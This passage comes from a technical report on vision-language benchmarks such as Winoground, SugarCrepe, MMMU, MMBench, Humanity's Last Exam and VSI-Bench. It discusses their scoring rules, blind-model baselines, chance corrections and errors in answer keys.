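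Each question is also a small program. "How many red things are there?" becomes three steps: take all the objects, keep the red ones and count them. Running these steps on the scene graph gives the right answer, so nobody has to label the pictures. The generator also rejects questions with unnecessary steps. If a scene has only one cube, for example, it rejects "What colour is the cube to the right of the sphere?" because a model could ignore the sphere and still answer correctly.

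CLEVR has 100,000 pictures and about a million questions. Within each family of similar questions, the generator keeps the possible answers about equally common, so a model that receives only the question has little to learn from. Such a model scored close to chance on questions about an object's colour (12.5%, for eight colours) and shape (33.3%, for three shapes). Models that also received the picture struggled to compare the properties of two objects and to recognise combinations of properties that were missing from the training data. Johnson and colleagues warned against treating a high CLEVR score as a goal, since a system with hand-written rules for these few shapes might do well and still fail on real photographs.

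*GQA* (Hudson and Manning, 2019) applied the method to photographs. Hudson and Manning generated 22 million questions from the scene graphs of Visual Genome, which record the objects, properties and relations that people labelled in each photograph. A model given only the question scored 42.1%, strong VQA models 54.1% and people 89.3%. The first score is high even though Hudson and Manning made the distribution of answers more even, probably because real scenes are more predictable than randomly placed shapes.

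### Winoground

*Winoground* (Thrush, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) returned to hand-written text. Four experts wrote the captions and chose the photographs. Each of the 400 items has two photographs and two captions that use the same words in a different order, such as "there is a mug in some grass" and "there is some grass in a mug". The model has to match each caption with its photograph.

The models give each combination of caption and photograph a number for how well the two match. Call the photographs *I*₀ and *I*₁, their correct captions *C*₀ and *C*₁, and the number *s*(*C*, *I*). Each item then gets three scores of 0 or 1:

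- The text score is 1 if the model picks the right caption for both photographs: *s*(*C*₀, *I*₀) > *s*(*C*₁, *I*₀) and *s*(*C*₁, *I*₁) > *s*(*C*₀, *I*₁).
- The image score is 1 if it picks the right photograph for both captions: *s*(*C*₀, *I*₀) > *s*(*C*₀, *I*₁) and *s*(*C*₁, *I*₁) > *s*(*C*₁, *I*₀).
- The group score is 1 if the text score and the image score are both 1.

If the four numbers are random, each inequality holds half the time. The two inequalities in the text score involve different numbers, so its chance level is 1/2 × 1/2 = 1/4, as it is for the image score. The chance level of the group score is higher than 1/4 × 1/4 because the text and image scores use the same four numbers. To pass, the two correct combinations must have the two highest numbers. This happens in 4 of the 24 possible orders, so the chance level is 4/24 = 1/6.

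The table shows some of the original results in per cent. CLIP is an OpenAI model trained on 400 million captioned images to give high scores to captions and pictures that match.

| Who answered | Text | Image | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 25.00 | 25.00 | 16.67 |
| VisualBERT | 15.50 | 2.50 | 1.50 |
| CLIP | 30.75 | 10.50 | 8.00 |
| FLAVA | 32.25 | 20.50 | 14.25 |
| UNITER (large) | 38.00 | 14.00 | 10.50 |
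| VinVL | 37.75 | 17.75 | 14.50 |
| People | 89.50 | 88.50 | 85.50 |

Every model had image and group scores below chance. A model can do worse than random numbers if it tends to give the same photograph the higher number with both captions. If it does this with the photograph of the mug in the grass, for example, its image score for that item is 0. Most models had a group score of zero on items whose two photographs came from the same photo series, which suggests that they were scoring photographs this way.

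The human scores are probably too low. At least ten crowd workers saw each pairing of a caption and a photograph on its own and said whether the two matched, and the share who said yes served as the score *s*. All ten accepted "the kid with the magnifying glass looks at them" for both photographs in its item, which produced a tie, and ties count as failures. Thrush and colleagues expected people to do substantially better if they saw both photographs and both captions together.

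### What else the items test

Diwan, Berry and colleagues (2022), in *Why is Winoground Hard?*, checked what each item requires besides compositional understanding. In 38 items, an important detail is blurred, tiny or otherwise hard to see. They judged the photographs unusual in 56 items and the captions unusual in 50. One such caption is "the water rests below the sail". According to *Semantic Composition in Visually Grounded Language Models* (2023), they labelled 78 items (19.5%) as needing complex reasoning. One of these requires knowing that "chaud" is French for "hot". Some other items don't test composition, because the reordered words form an idiom such as "fishing for compliments".

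The remaining 171 items had none of these complications. Models still did poorly on them, so the extra demands explain only part of the low scores. CLIP beat chance on all three measures only on the items that don't test composition.

Diwan and colleagues also had CLIP rank all 800 photographs for each caption. The correct photograph was in the top two for 54% of captions and in the top ten for 81%. A model could place it in the top two by recognising the caption's general subject, without telling the paired photographs apart, so CLIP often failed at something more basic than word order.

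In another experiment, the researchers added paraphrases of the captions, so that the two captions in an item no longer differed only in word order. CLIP's group score rose only from 9.50% to 9.75%. Simple classifiers could often distinguish the two sets of paraphrases using the models' internal representations of the text. The researchers concluded that the main difficulty may be connecting the text to the picture, though their evidence comes from only three models.

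### ARO and captions that read oddly

Winoground has only 400 varied items, so it can't reliably show which relations or properties a model gets wrong. *When and why vision-language models behave like bags-of-words* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2022) introduced a much larger test called ARO, for attribution, relation and order. It has more than 50,000 cases, each with one photograph and several captions. A program made the wrong captions by swapping or shuffling words in the right ones.

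In the relation task, a model chooses between a caption such as "the horse is eating the grass" and the swapped version, "the grass is eating the horse". In the attribution task, it chooses between captions such as "the crouched cat and the open door" and "the open cat and the crouched door". Chance is 50% in both. In two further tasks, the model picks the original caption from a set that also includes four scrambled versions, so chance is 20%.

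CLIP scored 62% on attribution and did little better than chance on relations. Yuksekgonul and colleagues blamed its training, in which the model learns to pick out a picture's caption from a batch of mostly unrelated ones. The model can usually do this from individual words. When the researchers shuffled the words in the captions of two standard image-search tests, most models lost little accuracy. They then trained CLIP further with scrambled captions as wrong answers, and the resulting model, NegCLIP, did much better on ARO.

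However, a model can often reject the wrong caption without looking at the photograph, because the caption describes something implausible, such as grass eating a horse. In *Revisiting the Role of Language Priors in Vision-Language Models*, Lin, Chen and colleagues (2023) gave only the captions to OPT, a language model, and had it choose the most probable one. The table compares its accuracy, in per cent, with that of models that saw the photographs.

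| Model | Relation | Attribution | Order (COCO) | Order (Flickr30k) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance | 50.0 | 50.0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| CLIP | 59.0 | 62.0 | 46.0 | 60.0 |
| NegCLIP | 81.0 | 71.0 | 86.0 | 91.0 |
| OPT, captions only | 84.7 | 79.8 | 97.9 | 98.6 |

OPT, a text-only language model, beat NegCLIP on every task. NegCLIP's gains could therefore come from learning to spot odd captions rather than from understanding the pictures better.

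### SugarCrepe's repair

Hsieh, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *SugarCrepe*, found the same weakness in ARO and two similar benchmarks, CREPE and VL-CheckList. On nine of ten tasks, a text-only model that judges plausibility or one that checks grammar outscored all 17 CLIP models they tested. They built a replacement from COCO photographs and captions in three steps:

1. ChatGPT wrote a wrong caption for each photograph by replacing, swapping or adding an object or property, or by replacing a relation. Its instructions asked for fluent sentences that made sense.
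2. People removed any new caption that was still true of the photograph.
3. A program used the plausibility and grammar models to compare the two captions in each item. It then discarded items until the right caption looked better exactly as often as the wrong one, by the same margins.

In the third step, an item whose right caption is more plausible by 0.3, for example, must be matched by one whose wrong caption is more plausible by about 0.3. This matching reduced both text-only models' accuracy to chance (50%) on the final 7,512 items. People scored between 97% and 100% on each type of item. The best CLIP models scored about 97% when the wrong caption replaced an object, but none exceeded 68% when it swapped two objects.

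Training with wrong captions also helped much less on SugarCrepe than on the old test. On old-style swaps, CLIP scored 69% after ordinary further training and 94% after training on swapped captions. On SugarCrepe's swaps, the scores were 71% and 76%. Most of the apparent improvement on the old test therefore came from recognising its odd captions.

The repair worked against the two text-only models that Hsieh and colleagues had used for filtering, but not against others. In *A Good CREPE needs more than just Sugar*, Udandarao, Cherti and colleagues (2025) trained caption-writing models and tested them on SugarCrepe's captions without the photographs. These blind models averaged 79–82%, compared with 73% for a small CLIP model that saw the photographs. The largest CLIP model in Hsieh and colleagues' results averaged 82% over the same seven types of item, no better than the best blind model.

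Caption length is one of the remaining clues. A wrong caption made by adding something is usually longer than the right one, and longer sentences tend to have a lower total probability. Choosing the caption with the higher total probability under LLaMA-13B, a language model, gave the right answer for 92–94% of these items. Using the average probability per word fragment instead lowered accuracy to 52% for added properties and 16% for added objects.

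Udandarao and colleagues recommend scoring groups of photographs and captions together, as in Winoground. As with the balanced image pairs in VQA v2, a blind model can choose the right caption for only one of the two photographs, so its text score is 0.

### Two scoring rules for the same answers

The group score can also hide some of what a model has picked up. Zhu, Zhang and Tang (2025), in *Test-Time Matching*, propose comparing the two possible ways to pair up the whole item. Under their matching rule, an item counts as correct if

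*s*(*C*₀, *I*₀) + *s*(*C*₁, *I*₁) > *s*(*C*₁, *I*₀) + *s*(*C*₀, *I*₁).

Suppose a model gives the mug item these made-up numbers:

| Photograph | "a mug in some grass" | "some grass in a mug" |
|---|---|---|
| Mug in grass | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| Grass in mug | 0.32 | 0.40 |

The model picks the right caption for each photograph, so its text score is 1. But it rates "a mug in some grass" higher with the wrong photograph (0.32) than with the right one (0.30), so its image and group scores are 0. The model passes under the matching rule because the correct pairing totals 0.70 and the wrong one totals 0.57.

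The sums cancel out any fixed preference. If a model adds 0.1 to every score involving the photograph of grass in a mug, both totals rise by 0.1, so the result stays the same. A blind model still gains nothing, because its two totals are always equal.

The matching rule is also easier to pass by luck. Random numbers pass half the time instead of one time in six, because one of the two pairings always has the higher total. The table gives both scores in per cent, with the chance-corrected values in brackets. SigLIP is a Google model similar to CLIP.

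| Who answered | Group score | Matching rule |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP-B16 | 7.25 (−0.11) | 60.00 (0.20) |
| SigLIP-B16 | 10.25 (−0.08) | 67.00 (0.34) |
| SigLIP-L16 | 13.00 (−0.04) | 69.50 (0.39) |
| GPT-4.1 | 69.75 (0.64) | 91.38 (0.83) |
| People | 85.50 (0.83) | not reported |

Much of SigLIP-B16's jump from 10% to 67% comes from the higher chance level, but the scores corrected for chance also rise. Random scores would rarely pass more than 55% of the 400 items, so even CLIP's scores reflected some of the difference between the captions. The four models rank the same under both rules.

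Zhu and colleagues describe GPT-4.1's 91.38% as the first Winoground result above human performance. The comparison favours the model, because its score uses the matching rule, while the human score of 85.5% uses the stricter group score. Anyone who passes an item under the group score also passes it under the matching rule, so people would score at least 85.5% under the matching rule, and probably more.

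The better rule depends on the use. The matching rule assumes that each caption belongs to exactly one of the two photographs, which is reasonable when testing whether a model is sensitive to word order at all. The group score is closer to checking whether a single generated picture fits its description, because that task has no second picture to cancel out the model's biases.

Zhu and colleagues also let models train on the test items without the answer key. The model treats its most confident pairings as correct, trains on them, and repeats with a lower confidence threshold. This raised SigLIP-B16 from 67.0% to 72.5% under the matching rule. The gain reflects what the model can learn from the structure of the test, so the 72.5% isn't comparable with the score of an unchanged model.

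GPT-4.1's scores also rose under the matching rule on two other tests with paired photographs and captions, from 68% to 89% on MMVP-VLM and from 91% to 97% on ColorSwap. SugarCrepe scores don't change because each item has only one photograph, which makes the two rules identical.

### Recent models

Before GPT-4.1, the best group score on Winoground was 58.75%, from GPT-4V with specially designed prompts. GPT-4.1 dates from April 2025, and newer models may well score higher. Zhu and colleagues didn't test GPT-5 because it didn't provide the word probabilities needed to calculate *s*.

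Winoground remains hard for smaller models. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026), which proposes a new way to train CLIP, describes it as one of the most difficult benchmarks in the field. *Inference-Time Structural Reasoning for Compositional Vision-Language Understanding* (2026) uses Winoground to compare model designs.

Models that aren't shown the picture still beat chance on newer compositional tests. *What Does Hard-Negative Fine-Tuning Teach Multimodal Large Language Models?* (2026) reports that on CompHall, where chance is 33.3%, Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 58.6% with the picture and 46.8% with a plain grey image in its place. On 500 additional questions about parts and wholes, InternVL3-8B scored 94.8% with the picture and 92.8% without it.

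## MMMU and examinations for experts (2023–2026)

Winoground and similar benchmarks require little specialist knowledge, so they can't show whether a model could read a medical scan or an engineering diagram. *Massive Multi-discipline Multimodal Understanding and Reasoning* (MMMU; Yue, Ni and colleagues, 2023) takes its questions from college courses instead. It has 11,550 questions in 30 subjects, from accounting and music to electronics and clinical medicine. Ravishankara and Persad Maharaj compare it to a "qualifying exam".

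About 50 college students collected the MMMU questions from textbooks, quizzes, examinations and websites, and wrote some themselves. To reduce contamination, the team advised them to choose questions whose answers were not printed next to them, such as those answered at the back of the book. The team left out law and linguistics because too few questions in those subjects need a picture, and discarded about 10% of the collected questions as too easy.

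MMMU's questions use 30 kinds of image, including photographs, paintings, charts, maps, medical images, sheet music and chemical structures. About 94% are multiple-choice, usually with four options, and the rest need a short written answer. A program looks for the chosen option in the model's reply. If it finds none, it picks an option at random, so a model that gives no answers still scores about 25% on four-option questions.

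For the human baseline, 90 students in the final year of a first degree, three per subject, each answered 30 questions in their own subject. They could consult their textbooks but not search the web. The team calls these students experts, though they were not practising doctors or engineers. It reports scores of 76.2% for the worst experts, 82.6% for the middle ones and 88.6% for the best. Because each student answered questions in only one subject, each figure must combine 30 people, presumably the weakest, middle or strongest student in each subject.

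At MMMU's launch, Google's Gemini Ultra scored 59% and GPT-4V, OpenAI's GPT-4 with image input, scored 55.7%. The best open models reached about 34%, about the same as GPT-4 without the images (33.8%). Random guessing scored 23.9%. GPT-4V did best in the humanities and social sciences (76.3%), but GPT-4 scored 53.0% there without the images, so part of that result probably didn't depend on vision.

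Subject experts also examined 150 of GPT-4V's wrong answers. They attributed 35% to misreading the image, 29% to missing knowledge and 26% to faulty reasoning. An MMMU score therefore depends on at least three abilities, and a model can improve its score without getting better at reading images. Yue and colleagues argue that an AI system with expert-level general abilities should do well on MMMU, but that doing well isn't enough to show that a system has those abilities.

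### Three changes in MMMU-Pro

One MMMU question asks for the five stages of a virus infecting a bacterium, labelled A to E in a figure. Each option lists the stages in a different order. Llama-3-70B, a text-only model, replied that it could not see the image but that the usual order of the stages pointed to option A, which was correct.

In *MMMU-Pro*, Yue, Zheng and colleagues (2024) tried to remove questions that models could answer without the images and make the rest harder to guess. They first had four text-only models answer each question ten times without its images. They discarded a question if at least three of the models got it right more than five times, then drew 1,800 of the remaining questions, 60 per subject.

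MMMU-Pro then raised the number of answer options from four to ten. GPT-4o wrote the extra options, Claude 3.5 filtered them, and human experts checked the results in two rounds. The experts also removed 70 questions that had no clear connection to their images, leaving 1,730.

For the third change, annotators displayed each question on a screen and took a photograph or screenshot of it, varying the fonts and backgrounds. The model receives only this picture and has to read the question from it. The official MMMU-Pro score is the average of a model's scores on the ten-option version with typed text and the version with everything in the picture.

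The table shows accuracy in per cent at each stage.

| Model | Original MMMU | Filtered, 4 options | 10 options | Question in the image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 22.1 | 24.9 | 12.8 | 12.4 |
| GPT-4o | 69.1 | 64.7 | 54.0 | 49.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 68.3 | 63.7 | 55.0 | 48.0 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 65.8 | 60.6 | 49.4 | 44.4 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-72B | 56.8 | 52.3 | 38.0 | 24.0 |
| VILA-1.5-40B | 51.9 | 46.8 | 35.9 | 14.1 |

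GPT-4o lost 4.4 points at the first step, 10.7 at the second and 4.3 at the third. The extra options seem to have made by far the biggest difference, but they also made lucky guesses rarer. The chance correction from the first section of this report separates the two effects:

- With four options, GPT-4o's corrected score is (0.647 − 0.249) / (1 − 0.249) = 0.53.
- With ten options, it is (0.540 − 0.128) / (1 − 0.128) = 0.47.

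The chance levels are not exactly 25% and 10% because some questions have fewer options. If GPT-4o had known the answers to 53% of the questions in both versions and guessed at random on the rest, its accuracy would have fallen from 64.7% to 59.0%. It fell five points further, which suggests that some of the new options were plausible enough to mislead the model. Corrected for chance, GPT-4o's four scores are 0.60, 0.53, 0.47 and 0.43, so the three steps had similar effects.

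The first step is harder to interpret because the two columns don't cover the same questions. The original scores come from MMMU's validation set of 900 questions, and only 577 of the questions in MMMU-Pro came from that set.

Placing the question in the image hurt some models much more than others, and VILA-1.5-40B did little better than chance. Failure to read the words explains only part of this. Two open models, LLaVA-OneVision-72B and InternVL2-Llama3-76B, transcribed the questions about equally accurately, but the first scored 24.0% and the second 38.0%. Asking GPT-4o to write out the question before solving it barely changed its score (49.7% with the instruction and 49.4% without).

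The wording of the prompt could matter more than any of the three changes. With ten options, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 42.7% when told to answer immediately and 55.0% when told to reason step by step first. The table gives the better of the two scores for each model.

Yue and colleagues estimated a human baseline for the new test from the original experts' answers, without having anyone sit it. They kept the results for questions with a written solution and treated the other answers as guesses. The estimates were 73.0%, 80.8% and 85.4% for the worst, middle and best experts. These may be too high, because the new options might have misled some experts who had written out a solution.

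The filter can also become less effective over time, because it relied on text-only models from 2024 and later models may be able to answer more of the questions without the images. The Mirage study, covered in a later section, tested newer models without the images in 2026.

### Rotating the answer options

*MMBench* (Liu, Duan and colleagues, 2023) limits the benefit of guessing in another way, by asking the same question several times with the options in different positions. A model gets credit for a question only if it chooses the right answer every time. The benchmark has 3,217 questions covering 20 abilities, such as locating objects and recognising social relationships.

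One of their examples asks how many apples are in a picture. There are four.

| Round | A | B | C | D | Model's choice | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | A | Right |
| 2 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | D | Right |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 3 | B | Wrong |
| 4 | 1 | 4 | 3 | 2 | B | Right |

The model fails this question under rotation, though it would have received full marks on a conventional test, which includes only the first version. A model that guesses at random passes a four-option question with probability (1/4)⁴, or about 0.4%, and one that always chooses A never passes. The program stops after the first wrong answer, so rotation takes fewer than four times as many queries as a single round.

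All 21 models compared on the public questions scored lower when the answer options were rotated. GPT-4V fell 10.8 points to 74.3%, and InternLM-XComposer2 had the smallest drop, 4.7 points. OpenFlamingo v2 fell from 36.7% to 2.6%, which suggests that an option's position influenced its choices more than the option's content did.

Fewer lucky guesses explain about half of GPT-4V's drop when the options are rotated. If every question has four options, a model that knew 80% of the answers and guessed the rest would score about 85% in a single round, close to GPT-4V's 85.1%, and about 80% with rotation. GPT-4V scored almost six points less than that with rotation, so it must sometimes have changed a correct answer when the options moved. Rotation also widened the gap between the larger and smaller versions of LLaVA-v1.5, from 2.1 points to 4.7.

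How a model's answers are read can have an equally large effect. Some models described their choice in words instead of giving a letter, and simple text-matching rules missed many of these replies. When Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 to match the unclear replies to the options, VisualGLM-6B's single-round score rose from 39.9% to 63.1%.

### From 56% to saturation

MMMU scores rose quickly. On the validation set, GPT-4V scored 56.8% in 2023 and GPT-4o scored 69.1% in 2024. According to AI Stats, a website that collects published results, GPT-5 reached 84.2% in August 2025 and Qwen 3.6 Plus reached 86% in April 2026. The developers reported these figures themselves.

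The leading models had passed the mid-scoring human experts and come within three points of the best experts. MMMU could no longer reliably rank the best models. The top score rose by less than two points in the eight months between those last two results, and each score has a margin of error of about 2.3 points either way if it comes from the validation set, as most developers' figures do.

MMMU-Pro left more room for improvement, but only briefly. GPT-4o's official score in 2024 was about 52%. Google reported 81% for Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025, and LLM Stats, another site that tracks scores, lists GPT-5.4 as the 2026 leader with 81.2%, a difference of about seven answers out of 3,460. Both scores are just above the estimate for the middle human experts. The test can still distinguish between weaker models, since the 42 models on LLM Stats average 64.3%.

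Some developers have stopped reporting MMMU and MMMU-Pro results for their newest models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, published with the model's launch in September 2026, includes neither test in its tables. The visual tests listed there are closer to specific jobs, such as finding a button on a screenshot or converting sheet music into digital notation. On the sheet-music test, Astra scored 0.84, compared with 0.19 for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI also reported results on a harder academic examination, Humanity's Last Exam.

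### Humanity's Last Exam

Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) designed *Humanity's Last Exam* to be the last broad academic test with fixed answers that AI would need. Nearly 1,000 specialists from 50 countries contributed to its 2,500 public questions, and the organisers offered $500,000 in prizes for the best ones. One question shows a chemical reaction and asks for the type of each of its three steps. Another asks how many pairs of tendons a small bone near a hummingbird's tail supports.

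Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) succeeds MMMU more in difficulty than in its use of images. About 14% of its questions, or roughly 350, require an image, so a model that can't process images could in theory score about 86%. The share of image questions may be low because the instructions to reviewers recommended converting images to text where possible. Images didn't make the questions much harder for the models available at launch. For example, OpenAI's o1 scored 8.0% on the whole test and 7.8% on the text-only questions.

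Contributors first tested each question on a group of leading models that included GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. The organisers rejected a question requiring an exact written answer if any model got it right. For multiple-choice questions, they allowed one model to answer correctly, in case it had guessed. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 attempts passed this check and went to human reviewers with graduate degrees, who scored the questions and suggested improvements.

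Selecting questions that models had failed guaranteed low scores at launch. GPT-4o scored 2.7% and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%. Phan and colleagues warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. They also asked models to state their confidence, and the models often reported high confidence in wrong answers.

According to the paper, models could plausibly pass 50% by the end of 2025. In OpenAI's September 2026 comparison, four models scored above 50%: GPT-6 Astra (57.2%), Claude Opus 5 (63.6%), Claude Fable 5 (63.8%) and Claude Fable 5.1 (65.0%). These models could use tools, whereas those tested at launch had to answer directly, so some of the rise may come from the change in test setup.

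HLE could still distinguish between leading models at that point. Artificial Analysis' *Benchmarking GPT-6 Astra* (2026) reports that Astra scored six points higher than GPT-5.6 Sol on HLE in independent tests, although the two models tied on the company's overall index.

### When the answer key is wrong

Specialist questions are also hard for people to check. HLE's reviewers did not have to verify solutions that would take more than five minutes to check. After release, the organisers invited the public to report errors, and paid students to work through a sample of questions in full. After the organisers revised or removed suspect questions, experts still disagreed with the official answers to an estimated 15.4% of the public set.

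The dispute has been sharpest in biology, chemistry and health. After an outside critique, Phan and colleagues had several experts review a sample from these fields and let the original contributors respond. The disagreement rate was about 18%, or 25% if one dissenting reviewer was enough to count a question as disputed. They argue that a single reviewer can easily miss a decisive source, such as a paper from decades ago, and that some answers come from a contributor's own laboratory work, so a disputed answer is not always wrong.

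*HLE-Verified* (2026), a project to check and revise the test, groups defects by whether they affect the question, the answer or the worked solution. Some questions omit a condition needed to reach a unique answer, some answers are incomplete, and a typing error in a formula can change its meaning.

The way HLE selected its questions probably increased the share of wrong answer keys. If the key is wrong, a model that answers correctly appears to fail, and the question passes the filter. Suppose that 3% of the 70,000 attempts had a wrong key and all of them passed. They would account for about 2,100 of the 13,000 questions sent to reviewers, or 16%. The 3% is invented to show how a small error rate among submissions can become a large one among the questions that pass. When Liu and colleagues built MMBench, they instead treated failure by every model as a reason to have a person check whether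 the question itself was wrong.

Wrong keys also limit the score that a perfect model can reach. Let *e* be the share of questions with a wrong key, *a* the model's accuracy on the sound questions, and *b* the share of wrong keys that its answers happen to match. Then

score = (1 − *e*)*a* + *eb*

A model that always gives the true answer has *a* = 1 and *b* = 0, so it scores 1 − *e*. If all of HLE's disputed answers were wrong, the ceiling would be 84.6%. This estimate comes from a sample of only 200 questions, so the ceiling could be anywhere from about 80% to 90%, and it would be higher if some of the disputed answers are right. If all of them were wrong and Claude Fable 5.1 matched none of them, its 65.0% would correspond to about 77% on the sound questions (0.650 / 0.846).

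A model can exceed the ceiling only by matching incorrect answer keys. It might make the same mistake as the contributor, guess luckily or have seen the key during training. A score well above the ceiling would therefore be a reason to suspect contamination.

MMMU's answer key appears to be more accurate. Experts examined 150 of GPT-4V's errors and attributed only three (2%) to mistakes in the benchmark. Since GPT-4V got about 44% of all questions wrong, this suggests that the key is wrong for roughly 1% of them, although three cases are too few for a precise estimate.

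Phan and colleagues plan to correct errors and add questions in a regularly updated version called HLE-Rolling. Scores on different versions won't be directly comparable unless researchers rerun the older models.

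## VSI-Bench, VSI-SUPER and spatial questions about video (2024–2025)

*Thinking in Space* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) introduced VSI-Bench (for "visual-spatial intelligence"), which tests the ability to remember the layout of a room after looking around it. Most people do this without effort but lack the knowledge tested by MMMU and Humanity's Last Exam. VSI-Bench has 5,130 questions about 288 videos of real indoor spaces, including homes, offices, laboratories and factories.

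The videos come from public collections of scanned rooms, which also record the size and position of the objects. As in CLEVR and GQA, a program uses these records to fill in question templates and work out the answers. People wrote only the route-planning questions. Four types of question have numerical answers: the number of objects of one kind, the length of an object, the size of the room, and the distance between two objects. The other four are multiple-choice and ask which object is nearest to a given one, where an object lies for someone standing in a stated position, which turns complete a route, and in what order objects first appear.

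### Scoring a measurement

Nobody can read an exact distance off a video, so VSI-Bench gives partial credit for numbers that are close. The measure is called mean relative accuracy (MRA):

MRA = (1/10) × Σ 1( |*ŷ* − *y*| / *y* < 1 − *θ* ), summed over *θ* = 0.50, 0.55, …, 0.95

Here *y* is the true value, *ŷ* is the model's answer, and 1(…) equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. The score is the share of ten tolerances, from 50% down to 5%, that the answer meets.

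If a table is 4 m long and the model answers 3.5 m, the error is 0.5 / 4 = 12.5%. That is within the eight tolerances from 50% to 15%, but not within 10% or 5%, so the score is 0.8. An answer of 2 m is off by exactly 50% and scores 0. The rule is harsh on small counts. If a room has two chairs, answering "one" or "three" scores 0.

### What models scored

Scores are in per cent. The first column shows the score from always giving the most common answer to each type of question. The last two columns come from *Cambrian-S* (2025), in which Yang, Huang and colleagues trained their own model, Cambrian-S-7B, on about 590,000 spatial questions.

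| Question type | Commonest answer | Gemini 1.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Cambrian-S-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object count | 62.1 | 56.2 | 43.8 | 73.2 |
| Distance in metres | 32.0 | 30.9 | 34.9 | 50.5 |
| Object size | 29.9 | 64.1 | 64.3 | 74.9 |
| Room size | 33.1 | 43.6 | 42.8 | 72.2 |
| Nearest object | 25.1 | 51.3 | 61.1 | 71.1 |
| Direction | 47.9 | 46.3 | 47.8 | 76.2 |
| Route | 28.4 | 36.0 | 45.9 | 41.8 |
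| Order of appearance | 25.2 | 34.6 | 71.3 | 80.1 |
| Overall | 34.0 | 45.4 | 51.5 | 67.5 |

People averaged 79% on a sample of 400 questions, 33 points above Gemini 1.5 Pro, the best model in the original study. They scored between 94% and 100% on counting and on the four multiple-choice types, and lost most of their marks on measurements. Both Gemini models did worse on counting than a program that always gives the same number.

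Yang and colleagues reviewed 163 of Gemini 1.5 Pro's wrong answers and attributed about 71% to errors in spatial reasoning rather than to misreading the video or the question. In one case, the camera turned right to show a window, and the model wrongly inferred that someone entering through the door would also have to turn right instead of left. Asking the model to reason step by step lowered its average score by about four points.

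Asking the model to draw a map of the room on a 10-by-10 grid first raised its accuracy on nearest-object questions from 46% to 56%. Given the true map instead, it scored 66%. These figures probably come from the 50 nearest-object questions in the smaller sample, so the first gain would be five questions.

### Training on the test set

Templates make it easy to write thousands of questions, but they also make the answers more regular. In *Benchmark Designers Should "Train on the Test Set"* (2025), Brown, Yang and colleagues, including several of VSI-Bench's makers, argue that an ordinary blind test is not enough, because it shows only what a model can already answer, not what it could learn from regularities in the questions.

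The method splits the test into five parts. A language model, Qwen2-7B, trains on the questions and answers from four parts, without any images or video, and then answers the fifth. This is repeated until each part has been held out once, so the model answers every question without having trained on it. If it scores higher than it did before training, the text of the test contains a learnable pattern. The method is meant for designers checking a benchmark before release, and the trained model is not a leaderboard entry.

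The table gives the blind model's scores in per cent. CV-Bench (2024) contains questions about counting, relative position, depth and distance in still images. MMStar serves as a control because its questions were selected to require the image.

| Benchmark | Before training | After training | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| VSI-Bench | 24.7 | 42.7 | 17.9 |
| CV-Bench | 47.3 | 60.3 | 13.1 |
| MMStar | 24.2 | 29.5 | 5.4 |
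| Video-MME | 29.2 | 33.4 | 4.1 |
| MMMU | 34.2 | 33.6 | −0.7 |

Some of the patterns are easy to see. More than half of the counting answers in VSI-Bench are "2". In CV-Bench's depth questions, books are the closer object in 60 of the 64 questions that include them, while a bookcase is never the closer object in the 42 that include one. Dishwashers in VSI-Bench are all about 90 cm long. A simple statistical program that relied almost entirely on the average size of each kind of object scored 61.4% on the object-size questions, close to the 64.3% that Gemini 2.5 Pro scored with the video. The program learned its averages from the test's own answers, but a large model may have learned typical object sizes elsewhere.

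GPT-4o answered 52.3% of MMMU's multiple-choice questions correctly without the images, so the small effect on MMMU doesn't mean that its questions require them. The questions follow no common template, so learning from some of them helps little with the others. Brown and colleagues attribute the blind score mostly to knowledge the model already had.

A model under test never sees the test's answers, so the 17.9 points measure only what it could exploit. But developers can use the same templates to generate training questions about other rooms. When Brown and colleagues trained LLaVA-Video-7B on 10,000 such questions, its score rose by 20.4 points with the video and by 18.8 points without it, so most of the apparent progress in spatial understanding didn't require the video.

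They also released a cleaned version, VSI-Bench-Debiased, using hand-written filters to remove 54% of the questions. The trained model's blind score fell from 44.7% to 32.0%, while its score with the video fell from 57.1% to 48.7%. This widened the gap from 12.4 points to 16.7, whereas removing the same number of questions at random left it at 12.4. The cleaning is incomplete, since the same training still added 11.7 points to the blind score. It also changed the mix of questions, removing 86% of the medium-difficulty direction questions but only 2% of the easy ones.

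The cleaning lowered Cambrian-S's score from 67.5% to 59.9%, a larger drop than that of Gemini 2.5 Pro, a general model, which fell from 51.5% to 49.1%. Cambrian-S still led by almost 11 points, so its specialised training probably taught it something about space as well as patterns specific to the test.

VSI-Bench is not saturated. *Space-X* (2026) reports 53.1% for Gemini-3.8-Flash in November 2026, and 66.4% when the same model worked inside a harness that searches the video for evidence and keeps a record of the objects it finds. The harness raised the score on order of appearance from 59% to 87% but did not change the score on object size, which a model can often estimate fairly well from typical dimensions.

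### VSI-SUPER: remembering hours of video

VSI-Bench videos are short and each shows a single space. In November 2025, Yang and colleagues released VSI-SUPER along with the Cambrian-S models. It joins many room tours into videos lasting up to four hours. They wanted to test "spatial supersensing", meaning building a picture of the surrounding world from a continuous stream and using it to predict what comes next. They also wanted to prevent models with longer input limits from passing just by taking in more frames.

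For the recall part of VSI-SUPER, annotators used an image-editing model to add an out-of-place object, such as a teddy bear, to four frames of a room tour, in a different place each time. They then joined that tour to others to make videos of 10 minutes to four hours. The model being tested has to choose the order in which the object appeared in the four places, for example on the bed, in the bath, by the sink and on the floor. In the counting part, the model has to count the objects of one kind, such as chairs, across all the rooms, and its answer is scored by mean relative accuracy.

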